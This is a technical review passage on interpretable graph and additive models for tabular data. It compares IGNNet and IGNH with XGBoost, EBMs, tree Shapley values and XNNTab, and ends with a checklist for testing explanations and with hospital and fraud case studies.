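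IGNNet, IGNH, GNAN and TableGraphNet do not select part of the graph before predicting, so neither the proof nor the experiments cover them. In IGNNet and IGNH, message passing can still attribute one feature's information to another. Necessity tests are also weak here, because removing a node from the final sum changes the log-odds by that node's score, regardless of which features its information came from. A test of feature scores must therefore change the columns of the table rather than the nodes inside the network.

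The idea behind EST works for any model of tabular data. The tester keeps the columns in the explanation fixed, replaces random subsets of the other columns with observed values, and records the largest change in the output. For example, a model might compute x₁ − x₂ + x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and a replacement value of 0. If the explanation is x₃, replacing both other features leaves the output at 1, so x₃ seems sufficient. Replacing x₁ alone lowers the output to 0, which shows that x₁ and x₂ matter but their effects had cancelled out. Because the largest change tends to grow with the number of subsets tried, random explanations used for comparison must be tested with the same number of subsets.

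All these tests concern the model. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) stresses that high fidelity does not show that an explanation reflects the process behind the data. Recovering a known graph tests whether it does.

### Checklist

| Check | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| Replacing the explained columns, edges or rows changes the prediction more than replacing random ones | The ranking does not reflect what the model uses, the items matter equally, or other columns hold the same information |
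| Replacing a group of near-duplicates has about the same effect as replacing its top-ranked member | The model can fall back on another column, so naming one is incomplete |
| The prediction holds when different subsets of everything else are replaced | The explanation leaves out something the model uses, or the changed records are too unusual |
| The explanation is much smaller than the whole input | Its sufficiency is trivial |
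| Changing one column mainly changes that column's own score | The score mixes several columns, or the features have a joint effect |
| A second kind of replacement value gives a similar result | The result depends on the baseline or on unrealistic records |
| Running the explanation method again on the same model gives the same items | The method is unstable, or it is choosing arbitrarily between equally good explanations |

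## Choosing between a graph model and a simpler one

A graph model still has to be compared with models that need no graph, even if its explanations pass every check. IGNNet and IGNH are the best-documented interpretable graph models, and their designers compared both with boosted trees.

### How accurate IGNNet and IGNH are

Alkhatib and colleagues tested IGNNet on 35 classification datasets against XGBoost, random forests, a plain neural network, TabNet (a network that selects features step by step) and OGNNet, their opaque variant of IGNNet. IGNNet had a higher AUC than XGBoost on 18 datasets, a lower one on 14 and the same on three. The six methods' ranks across all datasets differed overall in a Friedman test, but no two methods differed significantly in the follow-up Nemenyi test.

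Individual datasets differ much more:

| Dataset | IGNNet | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC2 | 0.881 | 0.739 | 0.550 |
| Covertype | 0.984 | 0.967 | 0.995 |
| Madelon | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.790 |
| Mozilla4 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| HPC Job Scheduling | 0.908 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Electricity | 0.901 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| First-order theorem proving | 0.776 | 0.858 | 0.854 |

IGNNet trails XGBoost by an average of 0.028 on the datasets where it loses and leads by 0.019 where it wins, or by 0.012 if PC2 is excluded. Both kinds of tree model clearly beat it on the last four datasets in the table, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. OGNNet and the plain neural network also trail the tree models on those four datasets (they score 0.929 and 0.928 on Electricity), so most of the shortfall seems to come from using a neural network rather than from the interpretable readout.

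Alkhatib and Boström tested IGNH on 30 datasets, half of them mostly categorical, and found it significantly better than random forests and TabNet and not significantly different from XGBoost. It beat XGBoost on 19 datasets, tied on two and lost on nine, never by more than 0.017. Its largest wins over XGBoost were on PC2 (0.881 against 0.683) and Poker Hand (0.994 against 0.907). TabNet, which doesn't use a graph, reached 0.997 on Poker Hand, so a graph isn't necessary to score that high on that dataset.

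### What these comparisons can establish

Every model ran with default settings, but IGNNet's architecture came from a search on three datasets, two of which, Electricity and Higgs, were also in the comparison. IGNNet lost to XGBoost on both. XGBoost's usual defaults build 100 trees of depth six, or at most 6,400 leaves per class, which is very few for a table as large as Poker Hand. However, XGBoost did receive the development rows as extra training data.

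*TabArena* gives an idea of how much tuning matters. Its developers tried 200 random settings for XGBoost, which raised its rating from 1,229 to 1,409. The ratings work as in chess, so a model that leads by Δ points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

of the comparisons. Tuned XGBoost should therefore beat default XGBoost about 74% of the time.

Each IGNNet and IGNH score also comes from a single split of the data. The two papers share 15 datasets, with training and test sets of the same sizes. On five of them, XGBoost's AUC differs by 0.01 or more between the papers. On PC2, it fell from 0.739 in one paper to 0.683 in the other, and TabNet's fell from 0.844 to 0.684. Differences in preprocessing may explain part of this, but the median gap between IGNNet and XGBoost is only 0.012, so another split could reverse many of the wins and losses.

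The Nemenyi test is also weak. It calls two methods different only if their average ranks differ by more than

CD = q · √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

where k is the number of methods, N the number of datasets, and q a constant that grows with k. For six methods on 35 datasets, q is 2.85 and CD is 1.27. One model could finish exactly one place above another on all 35 datasets, and the test would still find no significant difference. For the four methods and 30 datasets in the IGNH study, CD is only 0.86. That may be part of the reason why IGNH's lead over random forests was significant and IGNNet's was not.

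Showing that two models are equally good takes more than failing to find a difference between them. Researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, say 0.01, and find that the plausible average differences all lie within it. If the 35 datasets are treated as a random sample, IGNNet's average difference from XGBoost is −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to +0.011, which extends slightly beyond that margin on both sides. The spread across datasets matters more to someone with a single table, because a model that matches XGBoost on average can still score 0.08 lower on that table.

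### Against the tabular models of 2025 and 2026

Default XGBoost is no longer a demanding opponent. These are TabArena ratings from September 2026, as Prior Labs give them, with the win rates that follow from the formula above:

| Model | Rating | Expected wins against default XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, default | 1,866 | 98% |
| RealMLP (a neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1,474 | 83% |
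| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,404 | 76% |
| CatBoost, default | 1,355 | 71% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,352 | 70% |
| XGBoost, default | 1,203 | – |

CatBoost without any tuning does as well as XGBoost with it, so a stronger opponent would have cost IGNNet's designers almost nothing.

IGNNet's draw with XGBoost is not enough to infer a TabArena rating for it, because the two evaluations share few datasets. Only Heloc and JM1 appear by name in both IGNNet's 35 datasets and TabArena's 51. IGNH shares five datasets with TabArena and beat default XGBoost on three of them. *TabArena* reviewed 1,053 datasets and excluded, among others, those with simulated data or labels that follow from a fixed rule. Poker Hand has such labels, since the cards completely determine the hand.

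No interpretable graph model appears among TabArena's original 16 models, in the list of TabArena methods in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), or in the September ratings from Prior Labs. Adding one to TabArena would take little work, because TabArena publishes the other models' results and has a reduced version with one split per dataset, and 38 of its 51 datasets are classification tasks of the kind IGNNet handles.

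### Additive models

TabArena does include an interpretable model without a graph, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns a curve for each feature and a surface for each of a limited number of feature pairs:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Boosting builds each term from small trees that use only that term's feature or pair of features. Suppose the constant is −1.0 and the 65-year-old smoker from the earlier examples gets 0.4 for age, 0.3 for blood pressure, 0.9 for smoking and 0.2 for the combination of age and smoking. The log-odds are 0.8 and the risk is 0.69. If a non-smoker of that age gets −0.6 for smoking and −0.1 for the combination, the same patient without the smoking would have log-odds of −1.0 and a risk of 0.27. Anyone can work this out from the terms without running the model. The blood-pressure term cannot change when only smoking changes, whereas the score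 for call minutes did change in IGNNet's Churn example.

An EBM's contributions are exact, and a few lookups in its curves and surfaces give exact Shapley values. It can also learn exclusive-or from a single pair of features, but it cannot represent joint effects of three or more. How an effect is divided between curves and surfaces is also partly a convention. For example, adding 0.1 to the age curve for everyone over 60 and subtracting 0.1 from the age–smoking surface for the same people changes no prediction.

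In the 2025 *TabArena* ratings, which are not comparable with the 2026 ones, a default EBM scored 1,202 and default XGBoost 1,229, so XGBoost should win only 54% of comparisons. Tuning helps the EBM less than XGBoost, and tuned XGBoost should beat a tuned EBM in 73% of comparisons. A default linear model scored just 856, so the accuracy a user gives up for interpretability depends heavily on which interpretable model they choose.

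Without edges, IGNNet is an additive model, so an EBM is the obvious model to compare it with. Neither the IGNNet paper nor the IGNH paper includes one, and TabNet is the only competitor they describe as interpretable. Indirect evidence suggests that a default EBM and IGNNet both perform about as well as default XGBoost, and the EBM's terms are easier to read.

### Exact Shapley values for trees

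IGNNet's designers object that post-hoc explanations are slow and may be unfaithful, but this is much less true for boosted trees, whose Shapley values software can compute exactly. The computation takes one leaf at a time. For a given case and baseline record, let a be the number of features on the path to the leaf whose conditions only the case meets, and b the number whose conditions only the baseline meets. If neither record meets a feature's conditions, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, and it contributes nothing. Otherwise, a leaf with value v gives each of the a features

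v · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

and each of the b features

−v · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

For example, a tree might output 0 for non-smokers, 1 for smokers with a blood pressure up to 140 and 2 for smokers above that. The case is a smoker at 150 and the baseline is a non-smoker at 130. For the leaf with value 2, the case meets both conditions and the baseline meets neither, so smoking and blood pressure each get 1. For the leaf with value 1, the case meets only the smoking condition and the baseline meets only the blood pressure condition, so smoking gets 0.5 and blood pressure gets −0.5. The totals are 1.5 for smoking and 0.5 for blood pressure, which add up to the difference of 2 between the two predictions.

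Summing the contributions of the leaves across all trees and averaging over background rows gives the marginal Shapley values without sampling. A faster variant uses the number of training rows in each branch instead of background rows, but it only approximates conditional Shapley values. Both methods explain one prediction at a time and don't make several hundred trees readable as a whole.

### XNNTab

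Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, explain a neural network by what it has learned instead of by its input columns. They first train an ordinary network. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the last hidden layer h as a longer list of mostly inactive features, then computes

z = ReLU(M·h + b)

and the class scores are W′·z, a weighted sum of these learned features. To name each one, the software finds the training rows that activate it most strongly and searches for a short rule that describes them.

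The weighted sum is exact, but the rules used to name its learned features are only approximate. On the census table Adult, one feature responds strongly to 978 training rows, but its rule (women aged up to 18 who work at most 24 hours a week) covers only 236 of them. The rule would wrongly describe why the feature is active for the other 742. Some features have no rule but still affect the prediction. Explanations also vary in length, with about three active features per prediction on the spam dataset, 29 on Adult and 115 on Covertype.

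XNNTab beat a single decision tree on all seven datasets and logistic regression on six. XGBoost had a higher F1 score than XNNTab on six of the seven, with the largest gap on Covertype (0.942 against 0.878). The feature-graph model T2G-Former came within 0.01 of XNNTab's accuracy on the three datasets where Elhadri and colleagues list results for both, though the data splits differed. They did not compare XNNTab with an EBM.

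| Model | Exact | Approximate or missing |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | The contribution of each curve and surface | Joint effects of three or more features |
| Boosted trees with tree Shapley values | Shapley values for the chosen background rows | A readable account of the whole model |
| XNNTab | The contribution of each learned feature | What the learned feature stands for |
| IGNNet, IGNH | The score of each node | How much of the score belongs to the node's feature |
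| TabPFN with KernelSHAP | Nothing beyond the total | The Shapley values, through sampling |

### What each one costs

The times below are in seconds, for default settings. The EBM and XGBoost times are medians from *TabArena*, and the TabPFN-3.5 times are medians from Prior Labs, who used a large graphics card. IGNNet ran on a laptop and processed one record at a time, so it would probably be faster in batches.

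| Model | Training, per 1,000 rows | Prediction, per 1,000 rows | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 4.7 | 0.04 | Included |
| XGBoost | 1.9 | 0.12 | One pass over the leaves per background row |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 | Thousands of predictions per record |
| IGNNet | 29 to 848 passes through the data | 4 to 11 | Included |

Explaining one record with TabPFN-3.5, using 2,000 groups of features and 100 background rows, requires 200,000 predictions and would take about 88 seconds. Explaining 1,000 records would take about a day, or about 15 minutes with a single reference record instead of the 100 background rows. For XGBoost with 100 trees of 64 leaves, the exact method needs at most 640,000 leaf checks per record, which take well under a second.

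Tuning takes far longer than any of this. Trying TabArena's 200 settings takes about 690 seconds per 1,000 rows for XGBoost and 1,330 for an EBM.

### A table of independent patients

A hospital wants to predict which of its 5,000 patients will be readmitted, using a table with one row per patient and 20 columns. One patient's arrival does not affect whether another returns, so there is no reason to build a row graph, though a feature graph is still possible.

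Before fitting anything, the hospital should decide how much AUC, say 0.01, it will give up for a model its doctors can read. It then trains an EBM, tuned boosted trees and TabPFN-3.5 on the same repeated splits. If other hospitals will use the model, each split should hold out whole hospitals for testing. Suppose the AUCs are 0.846, 0.849 and 0.853. The EBM is within 0.01 of the best, so the hospital should use it and have doctors check its curves for anything odd, such as a risk that falls at very high blood pressure.

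An IGNNet with an AUC of 0.848 would not change this decision, because the gain is only 0.002 and its node scores would still need checking against exact Shapley values. If the EBM had reached only 0.820, it would probably be missing joint effects in the table. The hospital could then add more feature pairs to the EBM or use the boosted trees with exact Shapley values. IGNNet would be a candidate only if its AUC came close to that of the trees and its scores passed the check.

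### A table of linked transactions

Suppose a bank wants to detect fraud in a table of card payments with columns for card, merchant, address, amount and time. Other rows matter here because the seventh payment in an hour is more suspicious than the first. Cucumides and Geerts tested their patterns on real retail transactions. For recognising unique values, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.570 and a graph network had 0.998. For counting, the scores were 0.610 and 0.999. On the diamond pattern, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with 0.821 against 0.807.

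LightGBM again had no count columns, but the bank can compute some from earlier payments. Useful columns would be the number of payments with this card in the past hour, whether the card has been used at this merchant before, and the number of earlier payments with the same merchant and address. An EBM can then learn "more than six payments in an hour" as a step in one curve, and a customer can understand that reason.

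Only then is it worth trying a graph network, on payments later than all the training data. Suppose investigators can check 200 payments a day, and the models find this many frauds among the 200 they rank highest:

| Model | Frauds found |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, original columns | 38 |
| EBM with count columns | 61 |
| Boosted trees with count columns | 64 |
| Boosted trees with count columns and graph representations | 72 |

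Most of the improvement comes from the count columns. The graph network finds another eight frauds a day, but its contribution is hard to explain. The clinical-trial hybrid combined the original columns with representations from the row-value graph, and 9 of its 15 most important features were entries in those representations.

If the bank's data are spread over several linked tables, it should also try a foundation model adapted to such data. Prior Labs ranked its own TabPFN-Rel above several graph networks on 21 prediction tasks from relational databases, so a graph network may not be the best choice even for linked data.

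Given these numbers, the bank could use the hybrid to decide which payments investigators see first, because a person then examines each payment and the ones linked to it. The EBM with count columns is the better choice for blocking cards automatically, because the bank can tell the customer exactly what raised the score.
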